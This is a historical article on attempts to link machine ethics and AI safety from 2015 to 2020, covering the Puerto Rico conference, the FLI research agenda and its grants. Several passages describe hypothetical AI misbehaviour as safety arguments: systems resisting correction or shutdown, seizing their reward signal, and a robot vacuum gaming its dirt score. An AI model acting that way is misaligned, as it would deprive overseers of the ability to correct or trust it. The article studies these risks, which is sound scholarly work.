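# Attempts to connect machine ethics and AI safety, 2015–2020

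## Machine ethics and AI safety before 2015

Machine ethics, which some of its researchers call machine morality, is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their own choices. AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious unintended harm. Between 2015 and 2020, grants, workshops, conferences, statements of principle and one standards process brought people from the two fields together but led to little joint research.

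Machine ethics and AI safety developed separately, with different founders and very different machines in mind, though their concerns seem to overlap. If a machine acts without human control, its builders need some assurance that it will not do something terrible, and it seems sensible to give it some capacity for moral judgment. Machine ethics is also part of AI ethics, the wider field that deals with fairness, accountability, privacy and the social effects of AI. Machine ethicists differ from most of that field in studying what the machines themselves do rather than what people do with computers.

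### Machine ethics

Early papers on machine ethics dealt with modest machines. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) started from driverless trains, which already ran at airports and on some city metros. As a rail network grows more complex, so does the chance that a runaway train will have to take one of two tracks, with five workers on one and a child on the other. This raises the question of whether the control software should take account of who is on each track. Ordinary product safety, such as ensuring that a toaster does not catch fire, does not settle this, because a system that chooses among actions can minimise harm only if it can recognise which of its options are harmful.

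James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, supplied much of the field's vocabulary. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, following a scheme he had published the year before. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty designed into it, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor took his example of this kind from fiction, citing the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself, in that order of priority). A full ethical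 agent, such as a normal adult human, also has the consciousness, intentionality and free will that people usually attribute to one another.

Moor argued that the field should aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and to stop at implicit ones was "to be content with too little" as robots became more autonomous. He proposed measuring success by comparing a robot's decisions with human judgments and asking the robot for its reasons. He thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common sense, but he hoped that a robot without much of it might still do well enough in a narrow job, such as distributing aid after a hurricane.

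Machine ethics had its first large meeting in 2005, when the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson organised a symposium for AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI. AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers, including a design for a utilitarian household robot, a scheme for checking robots' actions with a formal logic of obligation, and several critiques of machine ethics itself.

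Researchers soon sorted such projects by where the morality comes from. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) set out three strategies, and *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) explained them for a wider audience.

In a top-down approach, the engineer picks an ethical theory and builds the machine's decision procedure around it. The Andersons did this with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. For each possible action, their program took every person the action would affect and computed

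total net pleasure = sum of (intensity × duration × probability),

with intensity on a scale from −2 to 2. An action with a 0.8 probability of giving one person mild pleasure (1) for two days scores 1.6. The program recommends whichever action scores highest. Such arithmetic is easy once the numbers are there, but an action's consequences have no natural end, and nobody can supply numbers for all of them. Rule-based theories have a different problem, familiar from Asimov's plots: the rules collide.

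In a bottom-up approach, the machine starts without a theory and learns from examples, experience or simulated evolution. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher, trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die that he had labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and the network then classified new cases plausibly. Guarini concluded that learning from cases was not enough, since an agent also needs principles to question and revise what it first learned. Wallach raised the further difficulty that nobody knows what goal to set for a system meant to discover morality for itself.

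Hybrid approaches combine top-down and bottom-up methods. One example is MedEthEx, a program by the Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen, which deals with a single dilemma. A patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. The designers took the top-down part, three duties, from medical ethics (respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good). They then gave the program four cases on which they believed ethicists agreed, and it learned from these how to weigh the duties. It learned to challenge the patient if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean any harm or a severe loss of benefit. This rule gave the accepted answer in the remaining fourteen cases, though the program covered only eighteen cases in total.

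Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) made the field known. Its subject is the artificial moral agent, a machine that makes, or is meant to make, moral decisions. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Wallach and Allen asked whether the world needs such agents, whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should design them. Most of the book is about design, though there was not yet much engineering to survey. The field so far consisted largely of philosophical reflection and a few experiments, according to "The Challenge of Moral Machines" in *Philosophy Now*.

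### AI safety

The first AI safety researchers worried about hypothetical machines, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human ability across most tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had suggested that a machine clever enough to design machines could improve itself, then use each improvement to make the next, in an "intelligence explosion". If that happened, people might be unable to correct whatever goal the machine started with.

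Safety researchers usually described such a goal as a utility function. This is a rule U that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. An agent with a utility function considers each action *a*, asks how probable each resulting state *s* is, and computes

expected utility of *a* = sum over all *s* of P(*s* given *a*) × U(*s*).

It then takes the action with the highest total. Anything the designer leaves out of U has no weight in the calculation. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the standard example of a superintelligence whose utility function counts only paperclips. It would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, including people, without any malice or malfunction. The Andersons' pleasure sum is a small utility function. A flaw in its formula produces bad advice when the program only advises a human user, but the same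 flaw could destroy everything the formula omits if it were in a machine that nobody can stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the problem its first long treatment in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He described the design features that a benevolent AI would need and warned against assuming that its psychology would resemble a human's. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose benevolent motivations stay stable while it improves itself.

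In 2008 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and preserve its utility function. A system that protects its goals will keep good ones, but it will also resist attempts to correct bad ones. Bostrom added in 2012 that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. His book *Superintelligence* brought these arguments to a large readership in 2014.

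### Contacts before 2015

Some of the people involved already knew each other. From 2002 a workshop in Baden-Baden, Germany, on ethical decision-making in humans and AI drew Allen, Wallach and the Andersons over several years, and Bostrom also took part. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made an early attempt to bring superintelligence into machine ethics when he submitted a paper on the ethics and politics of super-intelligent machines to the 2005 symposium. The organisers rejected the paper and offered him a poster instead. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard blamed poor reviewing and complained that the symposium had ignored reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. This is only Hibbard's account, but it is consistent with the machine ethicists' own writing.

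Allen, Wallach and Smit had dismissed the idea that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate humanity, adding, "we're not futurists". In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) was openly sceptical of a coming "singularity", when machines overtake human intelligence. The Andersons also had a tactical reason to avoid such speculation. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalled that most people at first regarded machine ethics as science fiction, so the two of them deliberately kept to immediate, practical problems, hoping to persuade at least some scientists that the work was needed. The field had little to gain from being associated with people who wrote about the end of the world.

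Mainstream AI researchers were no keener. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) described one group on near-term concerns, another on more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third on legal and ethical questions. The agenda thus covered both fields' subjects, but the twenty-five participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* did not include Moor, the Andersons, Wallach or Allen from machine ethics, or Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom from AI safety. Wallach and Allen posted the list on their blog that July. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of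 control. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had found the outside warnings too alarmist, and that many researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

Most attempts to connect the two fields came from AI safety researchers. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observed that machine ethicists typically assumed that artificial agents would be less capable than humans and that designers would improve them step by step within a human society. They thought this was a reasonable assumption for the near future, but would not necessarily hold for machines at or above human level.

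Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook, tried to place both sets of problems on one continuum. They began with a bank whose algorithm rejects black mortgage applicants and moved up to superintelligence. Generality is central to their argument. An engineer can foresee what will go into a toaster, but the builders of an AGI cannot list the situations it will meet, so they have to verify what the system is trying to do, and ethical reasoning itself becomes something to engineer. They wrote that building an AI that becomes more ethical than its makers might be "the ultimate challenge of machine ethics". Their suggestions for further reading included *Moral Machines*.

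The closest engagement between machine ethics and AI safety was "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a 2012 chapter by two staff members of the Singularity Institute. In the preprint, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) tested machine ethicists' proposals by imagining a "Golem Genie", an all-powerful being that enforces, literally and permanently, whatever moral theory it is given. A genie told to minimise human suffering would painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy human desires would rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. They argued that separate rules against harm would not help, because a powerful enough machine would treat them as obstacles to its goal. Learning from examples would not solve the problem either, since the machine may learn the wrong pattern. They illustrated this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story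 about an army neural network that was meant to spot tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

Muehlhauser and Helm preferred to work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, and they thought methods for learning preferences from behaviour might help. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does, is one such method. Their objections depend on the genie's unlimited power and literal-mindedness. They have little force against a program with eighteen cases and a human user, which is the sort of program the machine ethicists were building.

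Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) were blunter, calling attempts to make machines into moral agents misguided and recommending safety engineering instead. Their paper opened a journal issue on machine ethics that Guarini edited.

Allen and Wallach replied to the safety researchers in a 2012 chapter, which the forum post *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI* quotes at length. They wrote that "two separate groups" had formed around different expectations of how far AI would advance. They granted that a stable goal architecture would be valuable if anyone could develop one, but doubted that anyone would do so soon. They also said they would encourage further collaboration.

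### Five signs of lasting collaboration

Friendly remarks and shared conference programmes are easy to collect and prove little. Collaboration that lasts leaves traces, and five of them are fairly easy to check:

- Repeated joint papers, by authors from both fields who publish together more than once.
- Renewed funding, where a funder pays for joint work and then pays again.
- A shared venue, such as a conference or journal where both fields regularly present their work.
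- Mutual citation, with each field drawing on the other's results in its own research.
- A joint institution, such as a centre or programme with staff from both.

At the end of 2014, machine ethics and AI safety were connected mainly by citations, and these were lopsided. Muehlhauser and Helm discussed or cited more than half a dozen machine ethicists, while Allen and Wallach answered the friendly-AI researchers in two paragraphs. The closest the fields had to a shared venue was a single book, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which included Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter and reprinted the AAAI panel's sceptical report. Moor was one of its editors. The two fields had no common funder, joint institute or series of joint papers.

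## The Puerto Rico conference and the 2015 research agenda

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then less than a year old that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Within ten days of its end, AI safety had the public support of many leading AI researchers and a promise of $10 million. Two machine ethicists attended. The research agenda that came out of the meeting discussed machine ethics briefly, in a different part of the document from the passages on teaching machines human values.

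### The conference

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to bring AI builders from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, paid for the conference. The organisers kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House rule, so nobody could pass on another participant's remarks without permission. They did not make the meeting public until it was over, as the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* noted. The public record therefore consists mainly of the programme, some slides and participants' later accounts.

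The scientific committee had eleven members, none of whom came from machine ethics. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the institute's president; the three founders of the AI company DeepMind; and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel six years earlier.

After a morning of overview talks, the programme had four three-hour sessions. The first dealt with jobs and the economy, and the second with how and when anyone might build human-level AI. The organisers asked speakers in the second session to leave questions about machines' goals and about ethics for that afternoon's session on the intelligence explosion. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, spoke in that session, and Yudkowsky was on the panel.

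The "Law & ethics" session was held on the last morning. Its subtitle was about improving the legal framework for autonomous systems, and most of its description concerned legislation and liability, such as who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. The speakers were Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgment; Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of war and autonomous weapons; and David Vladeck, a law professor who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission.

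### Who was there and who was missing

The institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), reports 79 participants. The meeting's booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), covers 77 people. Two of them, James Moor and Wendell Wallach, were established machine ethicists. Both appear in the group photograph. The programme names neither as a speaker or panellist, though its lists of panellists may be incomplete.

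Moor's biography presents him as a pioneer of computer ethics and does not mention his work on machine ethics. Wallach's describes *Moral Machines* as a map of a field "variously called machine ethics, machine morality, computational morality, or friendly AI", as if all four names meant the same thing. People who used the term "friendly AI" were much better represented. The booklet lists five people from MIRI and six from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. Bill Hibbard, whose paper the machine ethics symposium had turned down in 2005, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had tested machine ethicists' theories on the Golem Genie, also attended. The booklet does not list the Andersons, Allen or Guarini.

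Among the other guests, Greene, Roff, Margaret Boden and Francesca Rossi worked on subjects close to machine ethics but were not part of the field. Boden, a cognitive scientist, had helped write a set of British principles for robotics. Rossi, a computer scientist, studied how to represent and combine preferences.

Many of the AI researchers regarded the gathering as one of the first to include people from other fields, but Wallach was struck by who had not come. In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, he, Gomes and colleagues recall that very few participants came from machine ethics, engineering ethics, resilience engineering (the study of how complex systems keep working when something unexpected happens), or the study of "normal accidents" (disasters that result when small faults in a complicated system combine). All these fields already dealt with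 machine safety, though mostly with near-term problems rather than AGI.

The report gives two possible reasons: the organisers knew little about this work, or they did not consider it a high priority. It includes no evidence for either, and Wallach, who edited it, had a stake in the answer. The attendance list does support the basic complaint. Wallach later joined Russell and Selman in proposing a series of workshops to bring in the missing fields.

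### The open letter and Musk's pledge

Soon after the conference the institute released an open letter. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which had helped with the conference, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than seventy people had signed by 11 January. The letter had about 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine* printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and more than 8,600 according to the institute's annual report.

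The letter committed its signatories to little, so people with very different views could sign it. It recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and explains this in a single phrase: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither superintelligence nor machine ethics, although it includes philosophy among the disciplines that should contribute. *AI Magazine*'s list of the earliest signatories includes Roman Yampolskiy, who had called attempts to build moral agents misguided, as well as Moor and Wallach.

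Musk promised the $10 million during the meeting, and the institute announced it on 15 January. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would pay for technical AI research and the rest for related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. In the announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted, Musk said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who thought safety was important. The institute then based its grants programme on the research agenda attached to the letter, so the agenda's wording mattered to anyone seeking a grant.

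### Four technical headings

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as the letter and first appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The first half of the agenda covers short-term priorities in economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The second half covers AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Both halves sort the technical research under the same four headings.

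**Verification** asks, "Did I build the system right?" An engineer tries to prove a statement of the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ,

where φ stands for assumptions about the world and ψ for the requirements. Programmers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. Robots are harder, because their designers know only part of the world the robots will work in. Systems that rewrite themselves are harder still. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot, in any straightforward way, establish that another system like itself is reliable.

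**Validity** is the question "Did I build the right system?" A system with a flawless proof can still behave badly if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong thing to require. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and collect it again. On a floor with 50 grams of dirt, one pass would score 50, while collecting and dumping the same dirt ten times would score 500 and leave the floor no cleaner. Proof cannot rule this out, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

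**Security** means stopping outsiders from manipulating a system. In the long term it also covers "containers", secure environments for an AI system that might itself do harm.

**Control** is the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" One short-term problem is how an automated car should hand the driving back to a person. The long-term difficulty, which Omohundro had described, is that a system trying to finish a task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Safety researchers call a system without that tendency "corrigible".

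### Where machine ethics appears

In the short-term half of the agenda, "Machine ethics" is the second of five items under "Law and Ethics Research", between items on liability for self-driving cars and on autonomous weapons. It consists of three questions: how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against almost certain, expensive damage; how experts in law, ethics and policy should involve the public in such questions; and whether national standards should cover these trade-offs. Only the first is about what a machine should do. None is about how to build a machine that can recognise a moral problem or reason about it, which had been the main work of machine ethics for a decade. The item is also the only one of the five with no references to literature.

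Russell and colleagues give machine ethics more attention in the section on short-term validity, though they do not name the field. They observe that engineers have to decide what counts as good behaviour in each application, and that designing simplified rules for, say, a car in an emergency will probably take both ethicists and computer scientists. Following Wallach and Allen, they add that an ethical theory may need too much computation for a machine to apply it in time, in which case the machine has to use an approximation that is simpler to compute.

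Russell and colleagues discuss human values in the other half of the agenda, under long-term validity. They mention machine ethics again there, in one sentence, as an example of a method that will probably not be enough. For powerful systems that act in many domains, they write, spelling out human preferences "in the style of near-future machine ethics may not be practical". Their example is a utility function that captures an entire body of law. They argue that even a literal version is far beyond anyone's ability and would work badly, because legislators rely on people to interpret the law flexibly and against a background of shared values.

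Rewarding a system for good behaviour has a different flaw, because a capable enough system may seize control of the reward signal. Russell and colleagues therefore favour research on systems that learn values as they run, and suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998. The method depends on the assumption that the person the system observes acts more or less rationally.

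The point about law is a good objection to top-down machine ethics. MedEthEx covered eighteen cases of a single dilemma, and nobody had shown how to extend it to a whole legal code. But as a description of the field, the sentence is about ten years out of date. Guarini's network had learned from examples, and MedEthEx itself had learned how to weigh its duties. Inverse reinforcement learning is what machine ethicists called a bottom-up approach. Russell and colleagues even mention methods inspired by "the way humans acquire ethical values" but cite nobody for the idea, which Wallach and Allen had discussed at length.

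### The citations

Two other documents help show how much of the machine ethics literature the writers knew. One is *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), an earlier draft of the agenda dated 23 January. The other is *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the institute's longer companion for possible grant applicants. The counts below include works on machine ethics and robot ethics but exclude those on autonomous weapons.

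| Document | References | Machine or robot ethics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of January 2015 | 95 | 6 | 6% |
| Published agenda | 85 | 3 | 4% |
| Companion survey | 137 | 11 | 8% |

The three works left in the published agenda are by Peter Asaro, John Sullins and Alan Winfield's group. Winfield's paper is about an ethical robot, but Russell and colleagues cite it for the verification of robotic systems. By comparison, eight of the cited works are by MIRI researchers, including two cited in the sentence that sets machine ethics aside.

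Between January and publication, Russell and colleagues cut a clause proposing three specific techniques for machine ethics, including reasoning from past cases. They also removed the clause's three references, two of which were to works on machine ethics. *Moral Machines* also disappeared from the reference list, though the text still names Wallach and Allen. This was probably a formatting accident, because the same thing happened to Russell's textbook.

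The companion survey covers machine ethics much more fully. Its section on long-term validity has a subsection on ethics, next to the passage on learning values. The subsection covers whether ethics should be a constraint on what a machine does, one of its goals, or its main goal, and whether to state ethics directly or have the machine learn it from people's behaviour, brains and writings. The survey cites *Moral Machines* by page for the direct, learned and hybrid options. Direct rules might be enough for a self-driving car, but they would be hard to make precise enough for a superintelligence. Learned ethics might be hard for people to inspect, and the machine might misinterpret the context of what it learned from.

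The survey then lists several technical questions under the name of machine ethics, such as how to compare ethical systems analytically and how to estimate the damage from errors in what a machine has learned. It also repeats Muehlhauser and Helm's objection that any explicit moral code is incomplete, and suggests in response that a machine combining several moderately conflicting codes might be more robust than one with a single code. This idea may have come from Richard Mallah, a contributor to the survey, whose conference biography lists "ethical ensembles" among his interests.

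Low priority fits the evidence better than ignorance as an explanation for the thin attendance from machine ethics. Russell and Tegmark were on the conference committee, Mallah was a local organiser, and between them they worked on documents that cite Moor, the Andersons, and Wallach and Allen. The survey also cites Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, the classic book on the disasters Wallach had in mind, but only as a model for a study of how well civilisations cope with their problems. The organisers could have learned of some of this work at the conference, but one web reference in the January draft has an access date of 27 November 2014, so drafting had started before the conference. The acknowledgements thank more than twenty people by name, but not Moor or Wallach.

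The survey's final section, on policy and collaboration, states that building safe general AI will probably require separate research communities to influence each other's work, but it does not name any of these communities. It also raises the questions of which collaborations matter most and what kind of organisation could support them.

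## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

On 22 January 2015, a week after announcing Musk's $10 million donation, the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of it. In July it chose 37 projects. Three, which received $675,000 in total, were attempts to build machines that follow moral rules or make moral judgments. A fourth was Wendell Wallach's series of workshops for people from machine ethics and AI safety. None of the four received money in the institute's second round, in 2018.

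### How the institute chose the projects

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and larger grants for research centres. Applicants for project grants had to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel screened these and invited some applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a panel then ranked them and adjusted the budgets.

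Proposals had to be "topical" and "impactful". A topical project aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable, though it also accepted near-term projects that looked like first steps towards long-term solutions. Impact meant expected benefit per dollar, and reviewers had eight factors to consider, from scientific rigour to the applicant's qualifications. Collaboration between fields was not one of the eight, although the institute described the research as interdisciplinary "by necessity".

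The call had only one item on machine ethics, which was listed under "Law and ethics". Its questions about autonomous vehicles came almost word for word from the research agenda. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on education, and 15% on law, ethics and economics combined. Machine ethicists who applied under that item would therefore have competed with lawyers and economists for the last 15%.

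About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Roughly one in eight received a grant.

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker then closely linked to the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000. According to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million, which the institute had to spread evenly over three years. A one-year project would therefore have left money unspent in the second and third years. The extra money paid for more projects and made short ones easier to fund.

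Open Philanthropy also took part in the selection. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. Open Philanthropy later said that he argued for eleven of the first-round proposals. Ten of them went forward and four won grants.

The institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and 12 of the 37 awards were below that figure. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. Open Philanthropy suspected that the round had lost some strong proposals from leading institutions because of the pressure to keep budgets small.

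### Why the published totals differ

The institute has published several totals for the round. Its July announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, put the awards at "about $7 million". Its annual reports for 2015 and 2016 both give $7.1 million. Its current archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts in the 2015 annual report add up to $6,704,830.

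Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution add up to $7.186 million, so "$7.1 million" is probably the amount available rather than the sum of the awards. The $11 million in the headline is Musk's full pledge plus Open Philanthropy's contribution.

The $6.5 million figure is harder to explain. The listed amounts were recommendations, and the institute paid multi-year grants in yearly instalments that depended on progress reports. It may therefore have paid somewhat less than it first recommended, though this is a guess. The shares below use the itemised total of $6,704,830.

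### Three projects on machine morality

Computer scientists led all three machine ethics projects. Vincent Conitzer at Duke University received $200,000 for the project *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Most AI systems choose actions only by their consequences. Conitzer's team wanted AI systems to also consider other things that people do, such as rights, family roles, past promises and motives. They planned to find these features by reading moral philosophy, surveying people, and using machine learning to detect what affects human moral judgments. They would weigh conflicting features using game theory and social choice theory, which is the mathematics of combining many people's preferences.

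This was a hybrid approach, like MedEthEx, but more ambitious. Conitzer's team wanted data to help choose the considerations, whereas the Andersons had chosen MedEthEx's duties themselves. The team hoped the work would eventually lead to highly advanced AI systems that act ethically, which fitted the institute's long-term priority.

Francesca Rossi at the University of Padova received $275,000, the second-largest project grant, to study decisions that people and machines make together, for example in health care. *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* proposed writing basic ethical "laws" as constraints on what a machine may do. Other constraints would vary in priority with the context, and a separate component would resolve conflicts between them. Rossi also planned to have machines learn ethical principles, so this project was a hybrid too.

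A machine is rarely certain what its actions will do, so Rossi proposed to limit the risk of breaking an ethical law. In its simplest form, such a limit works like this:

choose the action with the highest expected utility, among those for which P(breaking a law) ≤ δ.

If δ is 1%, a delivery robot would reject a short cut with a 2% chance of hitting someone, however much time it saved. A robot that only maximised expected utility might take it if its designers had given enough weight to speed.

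Daniel Weld at the University of Washington received $200,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning* (2023). Planning algorithms search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, but they cannot tell harmful side effects from harmless ones. Weld proposed to give machines "social norms that we can trust the agent will not knowingly violate". The word "knowingly" matters because a machine can obey a norm against harm only if it can recognise harm, so part of the project was to connect the words in a rule to things in the machine's surroundings. Of the three projects, this one came closest to the safety researchers' worry that a system will ignore whatever its designer left out of the utility function.

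The grants drew AI researchers into machine ethics but did little for the people who had founded the field. Moor, the Andersons, Allen and Guarini were not among the 37 project leaders. They may have been rejected, or they may not have applied. Open Philanthropy, which saw the applications, could not publish the rejected ones.

### Wallach's workshops and the borderline cases

Wallach's $180,000 grant funded the round's most direct attempt to connect the two fields. He applied through the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in New York State, and based his proposal on the same complaint he had about the Puerto Rico conference. He thought researchers working on different parts of the problem were often unaware of each other, so they missed chances to collaborate and duplicated work. He proposed three workshops, a special report and two public symposia. The Future of Life Institute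 classed the award as conference and education funding, together with a summer programme and a course in rationality skills for AI researchers.

Four other awards could count as machine ethics on a loose definition. Michael Wooldridge at Oxford received $125,000 to begin a code of ethics for AI research. Such a code governs researchers rather than machines, so it belongs to AI ethics more broadly. However, one of the project's workshops brought together people working on AI ethics and staff from the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, according to the University of Oxford's *Events and News*.

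Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. He planned to work out when an artificial agent counts as a causal, legal or moral agent, a question machine ethicists also ask. But the project aimed to recommend policy and did not involve building a machine that makes moral decisions.

The two grants on learning human values are the hardest cases. Stuart Russell received $342,727, the largest project grant, for "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning". Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, but the Future of Life Institute's summary of the project is mainly about systems that learn what people want by observing them. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for work on learning people's values without the usual assumption that they act rationally. People procrastinate, give in to impulses and plan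 worse routes than Google Maps. A program that assumed a smoker was acting rationally would infer that the smoker wanted to keep smoking, even if the smoker was trying hard to stop.

Both projects belong to value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match human values. It is less clear that they belong to machine ethics, because a person can want something morally wrong, and a system can learn what the person wants without learning that it is wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) does not separate value alignment from machine ethics, and presents Rossi's ethical constraints alongside Russell's and Evans's preference learning as ways to make machines act according to human values.

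### How much went to machine ethics

The answer depends on which of these awards one includes:

| Awards included | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, Rossi and Weld | $675,000 | 10% |
| Those three and Wallach | $855,000 | 13% |
| Those four, Asaro and Wooldridge | $1,096,974 | 16% |
| Those six, Russell and Evans | $1,666,913 | 25% |
| Bostrom's centre alone | $1,500,000 | 22% |

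The strictest count is the best one, since the other awards were not for building machines that take moral considerations into account. On that count, Nick Bostrom's centre, a joint venture between Oxford and Cambridge, received more than twice as much as machine ethics. Its grant was the largest the call allowed. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the money would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute on the long-term prospect of AI smarter than people.

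The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the call invited centres only on AI policy and forecasting, so even an excellent proposal for a machine ethics centre could not have won that money. Machine ethics did well in the project competition. Its three projects received an average of $225,000 each, compared with about $149,000 across all 32 project grants. Together they received more than twice the $299,310 that MIRI staff won for two projects. The reviewers clearly had no prejudice against the subject, but they could fund only temporary projects on it, while the safety researchers got a centre.

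### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy reviewed the round about a year and a half after the projects began. Many of the judgments came from Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the research agenda and helped run the grants, and who by then worked for Open Philanthropy. The institute's staff also read the review before publication. The review was therefore hardly independent, though Dewey and his colleague Howie Lempel were frank about their uncertainty.

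They treated the grant mainly as a way to grow the field of AI safety. They considered whether Open Philanthropy had been able to take part in the selection as it had hoped, whether the round had brought the expected benefits, which projects existed because of Open Philanthropy's money, and what it had learned. One benefit they listed was that the round had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring fields to think about working on safety. They did not consider whether safety researchers had learned anything from those fields.

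For output, they relied on the institute's own count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The workshop count includes every workshop that a grantee attended. According to the institute's 2016 report, the grants paid for 15.

Dewey thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more would probably not have happened without the round, and seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He was less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy, some of which might have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought these recipients would probably have done similar work without the money. Two more grants went to rationality training, which Open Philanthropy had since funded separately.

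These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects. The review leaves most projects unnamed to protect their leaders' reputations, so it does not show what Dewey thought of Conitzer's, Rossi's or Weld's. Open Philanthropy's earlier statement is a better guide to its preferences. Its examples of promising research included transparency, robustness in unfamiliar situations, forecasting and the learning of human values, but not explicit moral reasoning.

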